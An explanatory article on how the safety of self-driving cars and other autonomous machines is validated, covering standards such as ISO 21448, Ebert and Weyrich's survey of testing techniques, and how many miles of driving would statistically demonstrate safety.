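# Validating autonomous systems: how the safety of self-driving cars and other autonomous machines is tested and argued

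## What it means to validate an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis are the best-known case, but delivery drones, crewless ships and mobile factory robots raise many of the same problems. Validation is the work of showing that such a machine does what people need, safely, in the conditions where they will use it. Engineers distinguish it from verification, which is checking a machine against its written specification. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm described verification as checking that we are building the product right, and validation as checking that we are building the right product.

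A car's specification might have two rules for junctions: obey the traffic light, and stop for any person in the vehicle's path. Engineers test the car at thousands of junctions and it follows both rules every time, so verification succeeds. Then a police officer stands at the kerb and raises a hand to hold back traffic for an ambulance. The light is green and the officer is not in the car's path, so the car drives on. This is dangerous, even though the car has met its specification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the driving system of a fully automated vehicle to interact safely with law enforcement agents. But engineers still have to turn that general requirement into rules, training data and tests, which will omit any gesture that none of them thought of.

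*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) traces failures of this kind to the difference between what people wrote down and what they meant. Every step from product idea to requirement to code rests on assumptions, and where an assumption is false, the result no longer does what its makers wanted. The paper calls this the deductive gap. The tests usually rest on the same assumptions. A team that never pictured an officer at the kerb will not write a test with one in it, and its clean test results will then seem to support the design. The paper considers such misleading support more harmful than a lack of evidence.

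### Levels, limits and the chain from sensor to steering

"Automated" and "autonomous" overlap in ordinary use and in law. Strictly, an automated machine carries out a task by itself, perhaps by a fixed routine, while an autonomous one also chooses what to do next. Regulators mostly write "automated driving system" for what many engineers call an autonomous vehicle. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, however, a vehicle drives "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention (quoted in Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*).

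Supervision also separates the six levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineers' standards body. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed and a Level 2 system with both, while the human watches the road throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions and the human may look away, but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human fallback within its conditions, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 vehicle would be able to do the same on any road a person could drive. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for validation, because at Level 2 and below the makers can count on a driver to catch the system's mistakes.

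The "certain conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances for which the makers designed the system. The EU regulation lists rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and geographical area among the conditions a vehicle must recognise for itself. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that older safety practice left the limits to human judgment. A pilot, for example, is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. Without a pilot, the machine must not set off outside its ODD, and it must do something acceptably safe when conditions change at short notice. Under the EU rules that response is a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the vehicle slows in a controlled way to a standstill in the safest possible place. A narrow ODD therefore reduces what the makers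 have to validate, but they must also validate that the system recognises the limits of its ODD.

Most autonomous vehicles process information in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) sense the surroundings, and perception software turns their signals into a list of objects with positions and labels. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. A planner chooses a manoeuvre, and a controller converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. The EU regulation divides the driving task by time scale, with steering corrections and emergency braking happening over milliseconds, and lane choice and overtaking over seconds. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task.

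An error in an early stage carries through to the later ones. Suppose the perception software labels the police officer "pedestrian, standing". Given that label, the prediction that the officer will stay on the kerb is correct, the plan to proceed is sensible, and the controller executes it perfectly. Engineers who tested each stage separately against its own specification might find nothing wrong.

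### Where the danger comes from

Functional safety deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as broken parts and software bugs. Its standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Koopman and Widen lay out its definitions. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means physical injury to people, and a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. They point out that these definitions assume a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent, which is reasonable enough for a brake controller but false for the car at the junction.

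ISO 21448 fills this gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and its central term is functional insufficiency, which means that a hazard arises because the design cannot handle the situation, even though nothing is broken. Either the specification is incomplete, or the technology has a limit, as when one vehicle hides another from every sensor. The insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, exposes it. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of a long articulated bus it was following. The system had detected the back half of the bus, but its tracking software discarded it and tracked only the front half. Whether that counts as a software defect or a functional insufficiency depends on what the designers intended, and the line between the two standards is not always clear.

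German rules require a time to collision of more than three seconds at intersections, and a manufacturer that deviates must produce a state-of-the-art safety evaluation. The rules accept compliance with ISO 26262 as proof of the state of the art. Nolte and colleagues object that too small a gap in traffic is a functional insufficiency, so a manufacturer could follow the standard without examining the actual hazard.

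People can also cause the danger, deliberately or through carelessness. Deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity, which has its own standard, ISO 21434. The EU regulation classes foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger using the system in a way its makers warned against, as "operational safety", together with missed detections, fog and low sun, because no part of the vehicle has failed in any of these cases.

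### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 organises validation around scenarios, which are descriptions of sequences of events, including what other road users do. A scenario is hazardous if it leads the system being validated into hazardous behaviour, so the same scenario may be hazardous for one car and harmless for another. The standard divides scenarios into four areas according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know of them.

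| Area | Scenarios | What validation does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Confirms that the system handles them, and checks again after changes |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Evaluates the risk explicitly; engineers improve the design or narrow the ODD until the risk is low enough |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Looks for them, and estimates how much risk the undiscovered ones still carry |
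| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Poses no danger; shrinks as testing brings new scenarios to light |

The scenario with the officer at the kerb starts in area 3. If a test driver happens to meet such an officer, it moves to area 2. If engineers then teach the system the gesture and show that it responds properly, it moves to area 1. Dealing with known scenarios is ordinary engineering work. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is original because it deals explicitly with scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

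Area 3 never empties, so the makers have to argue that the residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, is small enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) describes explicit evaluation for the known scenarios and statistics-based testing for the unknown ones. It also warns that the size of an area in the four-area diagram represents the number of scenarios in it, and a single common scenario can carry more risk than a hundred rare ones. Finding many new scenarios is therefore weak evidence of progress unless one knows how often they occur. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard, ISO 21448, gives no figures for the tolerable number or probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk.

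### The open context

Poddey and colleagues argue that nobody can list every situation on the road, so Area 3 can't be managed by working through a list. They call this kind of environment an open context. A public road has infinitely many features and possible interactions, and which of them matter depends on the machine. Metal structures beside the road matter to a car with radar, while heat radiation matters only if the car has a sensor that responds to it. The road also changes after the car goes on sale, so a list that was good enough at release can go out of date.

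They support this with a thought experiment. Suppose an all-knowing observer could draw a boundary between the combinations of purpose, surroundings and machine that are perfectly valid and those that are not. Engineers would then only have to check their design against that boundary, which would turn validation into verification. No such observer exists, and even if one did, the boundary would be too intricate for anyone to use.

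The argument counts against statistics as well as lists. A sample of driving supports a conclusion about all driving only if it is representative, and judging that requires knowing which features of the world matter. Poddey and colleagues conclude that driving a very large number of miles cannot settle the question alone, though they keep statistics as one part of the evidence. Their argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it. It rules out proving that a car is perfectly safe, but leaves room for good evidence that the remaining risk is low, which is all they think developers should aim for. It also implies that validation cannot end at release. They want developers to write down their assumptions and build monitors that report when the world stops matching them.

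Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must generate scenarios beyond the prescribed minimum to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations, and should not limit the parameters of critical scenarios to values already recorded. These requirements extend testing beyond historical data, but only to situations that someone can foresee.

### How safe is safe enough?

If some risk always remains, someone has to decide how much is tolerable. That decision becomes the acceptance criterion, from which developers derive a validation target they can measure and meet. There are several competing criteria, and they require different evidence.

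Parity with the average driver looks like the simplest standard. It requires a crash rate for human drivers and a comparable rate for the machine. The human rate must come from similar roads and conditions, since a national average is a poor benchmark for a taxi that works only in one city centre. The EU regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. That is one death in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of non-stop driving by one vehicle, so a test fleet can provide little direct evidence about deaths.

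The average, however, includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Many regulators prefer the careful and competent driver as their standard. The UK Act uses it, as do the first global rules for automated driving systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the requirement as being at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than the average but vaguer, because crash databases don't record which drivers are careful and competent. Developers can filter the statistics to exclude impaired drivers, or they can model how a good driver would react and check whether that driver would have avoided the collision in each scenario. A proposed amendment to the UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises,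 would allow either approach or a mixture, without presuming that any of them is better, so two manufacturers could meet the same legal standard with evidence that nobody can compare.

A positive risk balance means that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers do. The *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links the criterion to the German Ethics Commission's 2017 report. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues for counting serious and minor injuries as well as deaths, though people often reduce the criterion to a lower death rate. It also argues for checking who bears the risk, because a fleet could protect its passengers while endangering more pedestrians. The evidence is a tally of harm across a whole fleet, which takes a lot of driving to compile. Koopman and Widen doubt that a positive balance is enough.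 San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency operations. Delaying a fire engine is plainly a safety problem, but these incidents would hardly affect a casualty count because nobody showed definitively that any of them had injured a person.

Under the criterion in the ISO standards, absence of unreasonable risk, developers identify and assess each hazard and reduce it until no single one is unacceptable. The evidence is mostly analysis and argument, and a good average safety record does not make a pattern of dangerous behaviour acceptable. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, similarly looks for defects behind patterns of crashes and, Koopman and Widen observe, has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall balance of risk. The criterion's weakness is that ISO 26262 defines "unreasonable" by society's moral concepts, which no test can measure.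 The EU regulation, in its 2022 wording, defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable situations, which turns the criterion back into a comparison with human drivers. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the global rules require a system both to be free of unreasonable risk and to at least match a competent driver. Requiring both seems sounder, since each test catches failures that the other misses.

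Others want a wide margin over human drivers, usually put as "ten times better". The UN, EU, German and UK texts that Nolte and colleagues reviewed contain no such multiple, only "as good as" or "better than". There is still a case for a margin, because what a society tolerates depends partly on the cause, as Poddey and colleagues note. People may be less forgiving of a systematic fault shared by every car in a fleet than of each other's mistakes. But a bar ten times higher takes roughly ten times as much driving to demonstrate from crash statistics, and a company that waited for the proof might hold back a system that was already saving lives.

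The evidence comes from statistical theory, experiments on learned components, mathematical proof, scenario tests in simulation and on test tracks, automated searches for failures, crash rates, crash investigations and monitoring in service. Christof Ebert and Michael Weyrich surveyed many of these techniques in 2019. Developers combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

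## Ebert and Weyrich's survey of validation techniques

Christof Ebert runs Vector Consulting Services, a consultancy in Stuttgart, and Michael Weyrich directs an institute for industrial automation at the city's university. In *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, published in the magazine IEEE Software in September 2019, Ebert and Weyrich (2019) argue that the two familiar ways of testing machines are not enough for autonomous ones. Functional testing checks one function at a time against its requirement, but in a complex system every function can pass while the complete system misbehaves. Brute-force testing means driving in real traffic for long enough to meet everything that matters, which costs too much. They would keep both methods but add "intelligent" techniques in which software chooses or writes the tests.

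Ebert and Weyrich put the difficulty more sharply in *Validierung Automatisierter und Autonomer Fahrzeuge* (2019), a German version for a trade magazine. Engineers mostly test autonomous vehicles by replaying recorded scenarios, but however many they replay, they may still be unable to show that the vehicle behaves correctly, because nobody can tell from its software why it behaves as it does. A car that has learned to ignore white clouds may also ignore an obstacle that looks like one.

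The article starts with a five-step scale: assisted, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The names resemble those of SAE's Levels 1 to 5, but Ebert and Weyrich attach a kind of behaviour to each step, by analogy with a person who advances from novice to expert. An assisted system does low-level sensing and control. The next three steps correspond to reactive behaviour, skilled behaviour, and the planning and execution of whole missions. The last is "cognitive" behaviour, in which the machine perceives, reflects on the consequences of its actions and acts. Testing is harder when a machine chooses its own actions, because the tester has no fixed sequence to compare with a specification. Ebert and Weyrich give no measure for telling the steps apart, and none of their ratings depends on the scale, so it is best read as an illustration.

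### A map with two axes

Ebert and Weyrich sort the techniques on a map whose horizontal axis runs from white box to black box. Usually, a white-box tester looks inside the software and a black-box tester looks only at its inputs and outputs. Ebert and Weyrich use the terms a little differently in their IEEE Software article. Black box means that nobody has insight into the method and its coverage, and white box means transparency.

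The German version stays closer to ordinary usage and uses the function test as its example. Suppose the code tells the car to brake if a person is ahead and the speed is above 5 km/h. A white-box tester can require modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition affects the decision by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each of them false in turn. A black-box tester ignores the code, puts a dummy in front of the car and checks whether the car stops.

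The vertical axis runs from manual to automatic. *Validierung Autonomer Systeme* (Haberstock, Löcklin and Weyrich) explains that people perform the techniques in the lower half by hand, while those in the upper half can run automatically. Automation matters because every software update calls for regression testing, and a team cannot repeat months of manual work for each one.

Ebert and Weyrich put intelligent validation in the automatic, black-box quarter. In InfoQ's *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, a later version of the article, they call that quarter their focus and say they want both efficiency and transparency from it. Wanting transparency contradicts the original article, which defines a black-box method as one without insight into coverage. The German map avoids this contradiction because its version of the quarter includes tests with known "functional or situational" coverage.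 Testers then don't need to see inside the vehicle's software, as long as they know which situations they have tried.

### The ten techniques

Simulation runs the vehicle's software in an artificial world, either alone or connected to real parts such as a camera. It saves money, but engineers can simulate only the scenarios they know of.

A function test checks sensing, decisions and actions separately. One test might check whether the software recognises a truck, and another whether it decides properly once it has recognised one. An integration test checks that the components work together. There are many interfaces between them, so testers easily miss some, and when an integration test fails they have trouble finding the faulty component.

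Fault injection means causing faults on purpose. Engineers force a wrong voltage onto a circuit, or expose a chip to radiation so that a bit in its memory flips, and check whether the system handles the fault. In the ratings table, the term also covers estimating how many defects remain. Engineers usually do this by planting known defects in the software and counting how many the tests find. If the tests find eight of ten planted defects and 40 genuine ones, they seem to catch 80% of defects, which suggests about 50 genuine defects in all, with ten still undiscovered. The estimate is accurate only if planted defects are as easy to find as genuine ones.

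Negative requirements state what must never happen. Specifications usually leave them implicit, so Ebert and Weyrich recommend writing them down as misuse, abuse and confuse cases. They do not define the three terms. Presumably a passenger opening a door on the motorway would be a misuse case, an attacker jamming the radar would be an abuse case, and a driver wrongly believing that the car is steering itself would be a confuse case.

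The next row of the table covers two older methods of safety analysis that are done on paper. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the components one by one, ask how each could fail, and trace the consequences for the whole system. For example, a dirty lens could hide a pedestrian, so the car does not brake. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from the accident and work back to its causes. The car hits a pedestrian if the brakes fail, or if the camera and the lidar both miss the person. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But thick fog can blind both sensors at once, which makes the true figure far higher, and the analysis will only account for fog if an engineer thinks of it. Ebert and Weyrich consider both methods well established but laborious, and heavily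 dependent on what the engineers know.

Experiments measure how the system holds up under heavy load or heat. They cover a wide range of electrical equipment with almost no automation. Specific quality tests each examine one property, often security. In penetration testing, hired attackers try to break in, and in fuzzing, a program repeatedly feeds the system random or malformed input.

Brute-force road use puts the finished vehicle into real traffic and records its sensor data. It is the most realistic technique, and it exercises every part at once. But most of the test cases are redundant, and nobody can tell which situations are still missing. Intelligent validation, the last row, covers methods in which software generates and selects tests according to the situation.

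Ebert and Weyrich rate each technique with a plus, a zero or a minus. The second column shows where it stands on their map.

| Technique | Place on the map | Coverage | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | All four quarters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Function test | White box, manual | 0 | + | + |
| Integration test | Absent | 0 | + | + |
| Fault injection | White box, manual | − | + | − |
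| Negative requirements | White box, manual | 0 | + | + |
| FMEA and FTA | White box, manual | 0 | + | + |
| Experiments | Black box, manual | + | + | 0 |
| Specific quality tests | Black box, manual | − | − | + |
| Brute-force road use | Black box, manual or automatic | 0 | + | − |
| Intelligent validation | Black box, automatic | + | + | + |

They do not define the marks, explain how they arrived at them or report any experiment, so the table records the judgement of two experienced people. That judgement was not very consistent, since three of the ten marks for effectiveness are different in *Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which they published in ATZ electronics the same month. There, function tests get a zero instead of a plus, specific quality tests a zero instead of a minus, and fault injection a minus instead of a plus. The marks for coverage and efficiency are the same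 in both.

Intelligent validation is the only technique with a plus in every column. Ebert and Weyrich are developing it themselves, and the simulation tools they list include a Vector-branded product. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but it is a reason to want a comparison that someone else could repeat. Some ratings also seem inconsistent with the remarks beside them. Simulation needs a lot of computing power and gets a zero for efficiency. Intelligent validation also needs a lot of computing power, takes great effort to set up and has few tools available, yet it gets a plus for efficiency.

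The table is more useful as a list of weaknesses. It shows, for instance, that simulation is limited to known scenarios, while brute-force testing can encounter unknown ones but gives no indication of how many are left. The table has no separate row for mathematical proof, or for monitoring in service, although Ebert and Weyrich insist that validation must continue throughout the product's life.

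### Intelligent testing: what to test after an update

For each technique, Ebert and Weyrich also note what a team would have to repeat after a change. For brute-force testing, they list driving again and mark it as inefficient. Haberstock and colleagues describe the problem of retesting a distributed system, where many control units depend on one another. Retesting everything after each update is infeasible, but testing only the changed unit is not enough because the change may cause a malfunction elsewhere.

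Intelligent testing is meant to find the tests in between. Ebert and Weyrich describe it in six steps, which are easiest to follow with an invented example. Suppose a packing line has separate control units for a light barrier that detects parcels, a conveyor, a robot arm that lifts the parcels off, a labelling machine and the ventilation. An update makes the conveyor brake more gently so that parcels do not topple.

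1. Engineers build a model of each component and a model of the dependencies between them. The conveyor reacts to the light barrier, the arm to the conveyor and the labelling machine to the arm. The ventilation works independently.
2. They develop a test strategy that can adapt to circumstances, for example by testing any movement near people more thoroughly.
3. The change has to be identified and located. Here it is in the conveyor, which now takes 0.6 seconds to stop instead of 0.2.
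4. The software puts together the models that the change could affect: conveyor, arm and labelling machine.
5. It analyses the impact. The arm closes its gripper 0.4 seconds after the conveyor starts to brake. Before the update the parcel was standing still by then, but now it is still moving.
6. It selects the test cases that give the necessary coverage for the least effort. Out of 300 tests it might choose the 60 that involve the conveyor, the arm and the handover between them.

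A test of the conveyor alone would have passed, since the conveyor does exactly what the update was supposed to make it do.

According to Ebert and Weyrich, the method requires only the specifications of the control models and of their *intended* interaction with other modules. This reduces the effort, but it also means the method can miss interactions that nobody specified. For example, if the conveyor and the light barrier share a power supply, the new way of braking could make the voltage dip briefly. If no specification mentions the shared supply, the dependency model will not contain it and the software will have no basis for selecting a test for it. Poddey and colleagues' objection to tests that share the designers' assumptions applies fully here. Ebert and Weyrich recommend the method from industrial experience but do not report how many tests it saved or how many faults it missed.

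Haberstock and colleagues suggest a practice that would guard against some of these omissions. Every change must pass a fixed set of especially critical scenarios, which they call a gatekeeper, before it enters the shared code. A release candidate must pass a larger set. The gatekeeper tests run regardless of what the dependency model contains, so they can reveal a connection missing from the model if it affects one of the chosen scenarios.

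### Cognitive testing: comparing rules

Ebert and Weyrich use the name "cognitive testing" for two different procedures. In IEEE Software, it is the title of the box that describes the update method. In the ATZ electronics article and on InfoQ, they use it for a procedure that checks behaviour against rules.

The procedure starts from a database of scenarios and disturbances, with a target behaviour defined for critical situations. A test system turns each scenario into signals for the vehicle's cameras, radar and communication links, and varies conditions such as lighting. Software then analyses the vehicle's reactions to extract the rules it appears to follow. The verdict depends on how far these rules deviate from target rules, which come from laws, experience, human expertise, ethics committees' guidelines and simulations.

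Ebert and Weyrich's example is a child who suddenly appears in front of the car. In an illustration with invented numbers, the target rule is that the car brakes at once when a person enters its lane, and engineers run the scenario at 20 light levels, from noon to night. The car starts to brake within half a second at the 14 brightest levels, but takes a second and a half at the six darkest. The extracted rule would be roughly that the car brakes at once for a person ahead if the light is good, and brakes late if the light is poor. Ebert and Weyrich call such rules fuzzy because "good" and "poor" have no sharp boundary. Braking late violates the target rule, and at 50 km/h the car travels about 14 metres further during the extra second. Engineers can now state the fault and the condition that triggers it in one sentence.

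This idea is attractive for software that a person cannot read, especially neural networks. Haberstock and colleagues would also use the deviations to choose the next tests, so that a few in the critical region replace many elsewhere. But an extracted rule summarises only the runs it was drawn from. The same car might react differently to a child on a scooter, and the rule would not show it. Ebert and Weyrich concede on InfoQ that extracted rules are typically hard to understand, and that using them for the systematic validation a safety case requires remains a challenge.

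The target rules are also a limitation, because they serve as the test oracle, the reference used to judge whether a test was passed. If they don't cover gestures, the car that drives past a police officer's raised hand will pass, because its extracted rule, "go if the light is green and the path is clear", is consistent with them.

### The 2022 follow-up

Ebert, Bajaj and Weyrich (2022), in *Testing Software Systems*, dropped the pluses and minuses of the earlier survey. For each of twelve testing activities, they list the defects it finds, its blind spots, the tools and the effort. They draw on standards, industry practice and three decades of their own experience. The entries are still expert judgement, but they are more useful to an engineer because a blind spot in one method shows where to add another.

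Cognitive testing looks less perfect in this form. The effort is "high", though much of it is automated. The blind spots include quality requirements, and testers have difficulty locating a known fault in the software or hardware. The authors seem to have changed their minds about function tests. In 2019 they listed coverage of all the AI aspects of a system (sensing, decisions and actions) as a strength of these tests. In 2022 they listed AI and adaptive systems as a blind spot of software function testing.

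The follow-up also reframes cognitive testing as a cycle of four steps. The test system first *learns* by collecting rules and grouping situations into scenarios. It then *models* test cases for each scenario according to how severe and frequent the danger is. Next, it *selects* the cases that suit the purpose, such as checking an update. Finally, it *tests* with the smallest adequate set before people decide on release.

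The article compares the four steps to the work of a driving examiner, who also knows the rules, prepares tasks, chooses some of them and conducts the exam. Although an introductory note mentions a case study on testing AI systems, the article names no vehicle that underwent the procedure and gives no results. The analogy also has a weakness. An examiner can judge a person on one short drive partly because people who handle a busy junction well can usually also recognise a pedestrian in an unusual coat. That inference is much less secure for a machine.

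### How far other evidence bears the survey out

Ebert and Weyrich illustrate the need for better validation with several accidents, without giving references. One automated car mistook a white truck for a cloud, and another overlooked pedestrians. In another story, a driver has a heart attack, and the car carries on by itself and kills a mother and child while avoiding a tree. They name no place, date or model, so a reader cannot check whether the automation caused the deaths. In IEEE Software they present the story as an ethical dilemma, because hitting the tree might have killed the driver, but in the German version they use it to show that the requirements for the car were inadequate.

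Their numbers also need care. The IEEE Software version has automation cutting *deadly* accidents by 90%. The InfoQ version changes this to up to 90% of accidents, with a reference to a paper on how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate reliability.

To support the argument about cost, Ebert and Weyrich write in IEEE Software that one stereo video camera produces 100 gigabytes of data per kilometre. On InfoQ the figure is 100 gigabytes per minute, which is the same rate only at 60 km/h. The per-kilometre figure probably came from industry publicity, since Just Auto gives the same one for Bosch's stereo camera in an item about a joint project of Bosch and Daimler. EM360Tech quotes a Bosch board member who says an entire self-driving car produces up to one gigabyte a second, or 60 gigabytes a minute. If so, a single camera cannot produce 100 gigabytes a minute, and it could produce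 100 gigabytes per kilometre only at 36 km/h or less. The argument still holds, because even 60 gigabytes a minute is 3.6 terabytes an hour, far more than people could look through.

A study from outside Stuttgart gives the main thesis better support. For *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Song, Engström and Runeson reviewed 45 papers, held a focus group with eight participants and interviewed five practitioners from the automotive, mobility and manufacturing industries. They too concluded that brute-force testing will never scale to autonomous systems and that conventional methods are inadequate. Yet they found that conventional methods still take up most of the testing effort, from tests of single units of code to road trials. One interviewee wanted to put most of the effort into worst-case scenarios because covering every possible case would be too expensive.

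Song and colleagues' study is small. They recruited through their own contacts, and most members of the focus group were researchers. Most of the findings about techniques came from the literature, because the practitioners tended to know only one or two approaches. The study supports the claim that the old methods fall short, but it does not show that intelligent validation solves the problem. Song and colleagues found that academic proposals were mostly adaptations of conventional methods, and they left the comparison of techniques in real industrial settings to future work.

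NIST, the US standards institute, cites one such comparison, a 2023 experiment by Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa on automated driving systems. They compared three ways of generating tests: at random, by a search that homes in on failures, and by combinatorial testing, which in this case tried every combination of values for any three parameters. Combinatorial testing found all the types of fault on the researchers' list, while the other two methods did not do so in every experiment. One result does not rank the methods for all vehicles, but it gives a reason to prefer one technique to another, which Ebert and Weyrich's marks cannot do.

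Ebert and Weyrich also agree with those who want machines to be at least ten times better than people, which they consider necessary for public trust. They give no calculation for this figure and do not explain how a developer would show that a vehicle had reached it. Of their ten techniques, only brute-force road use could directly produce a crash rate to compare with that of human drivers, and they give it a minus for efficiency.

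## How much driving would prove safety

Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars have a lower death rate, a developer has to drive them far enough for the comparison to be statistically meaningful. Kalra and Paddock calculated that distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

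### A test with no deaths

The shortest test is one in which the cars kill nobody. Suppose the fleet's true death rate is r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and if each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n such miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a very small r this is almost exactly e^(−rn). A fleet that is no safer than human drivers might get through the test by luck, and the tester wants the chance of that to be small. For a test at 95% confidence it is 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives:

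miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / rate

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3. Dividing it by the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives 275 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause three deaths on average. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it. In the commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) adds that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. But the developer would then have to put all 10,000 on the road before their safety had been shown.

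The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. It rises to 422 million miles at 99% and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. ISO 21448 uses the same formula in an example about automatic emergency braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the example assumes 67% confidence and that the standard sets no minimum confidence level. At 67%, about 100 million miles would be enough.

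A confidence level of 95% means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass the test at most one time in 20. The figure is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the cars are safer than people.

### The margin over human drivers

How often a good fleet passes depends on how good it is. The formula e^(−rn) gives these chances for the 275-million-mile test:

| True safety of the fleet | Deaths expected in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
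|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| 20% fewer deaths | 2.4 | 9% |
| Half as many deaths | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth as many deaths | 0.3 | 74% |

A fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would fail this test nine times out of ten, even though it would save thousands of lives a year if it replaced them all. A fleet ten times safer than people would usually pass, but passing would show only that it was safer than people. Proving that it was ten times safer, the margin Ebert and Weyrich ask for, takes about 2.75 billion miles without a death. A fleet exactly ten times safer would pass that longer test only 5% of the time. A fleet would need to be a hundred times safer than people to have a 74% chance of passing.

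A longer test can allow some deaths. Allowing one takes 435 million miles at the same confidence, and the fleet that is ten times safer passes 92% of the time. Testers must set the number of deaths allowed before they start. Suppose a developer plans the 275-million-mile test, has one death, and then decides to continue to 435 million. A fleet no safer than human drivers now has a second opportunity to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5% to 7.6%. Sequential tests avoid this problem by fixing the stopping rules in advance, but Betschinske and colleagues find that they reduce the distance needed mainly when failures occur.

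Kalra and Paddock also ask how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. It must drive far enough to record about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count, and (1.96 / 0.2)² is about 96. They then ask how far a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers must drive to show that it is safer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43, and a test at 95% confidence has only an even chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles.

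| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if it is 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

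For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the last figure becomes 215 billion miles. Even these distances are somewhat optimistic, because the calculations assume that the human death rate is known and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better at protecting people, so a fleet that takes years to finish its test may be compared with an outdated rate.

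### The same problem in aircraft software

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before robotaxis existed. Safety-critical systems on civil aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

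In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies.

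They also considered whether engineers could fix each bug as testing revealed it and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Even with testing at 1,000 times normal speed, finding the last bug in a slow system that receives one input a minute would take 42 years.

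Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Testing it nearly 12 times as long improved its average time between failures less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that rarely cause failures remain. Their rule of thumb is that a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again before it fails, if nothing else is known about it. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of driving another 275 million without one.

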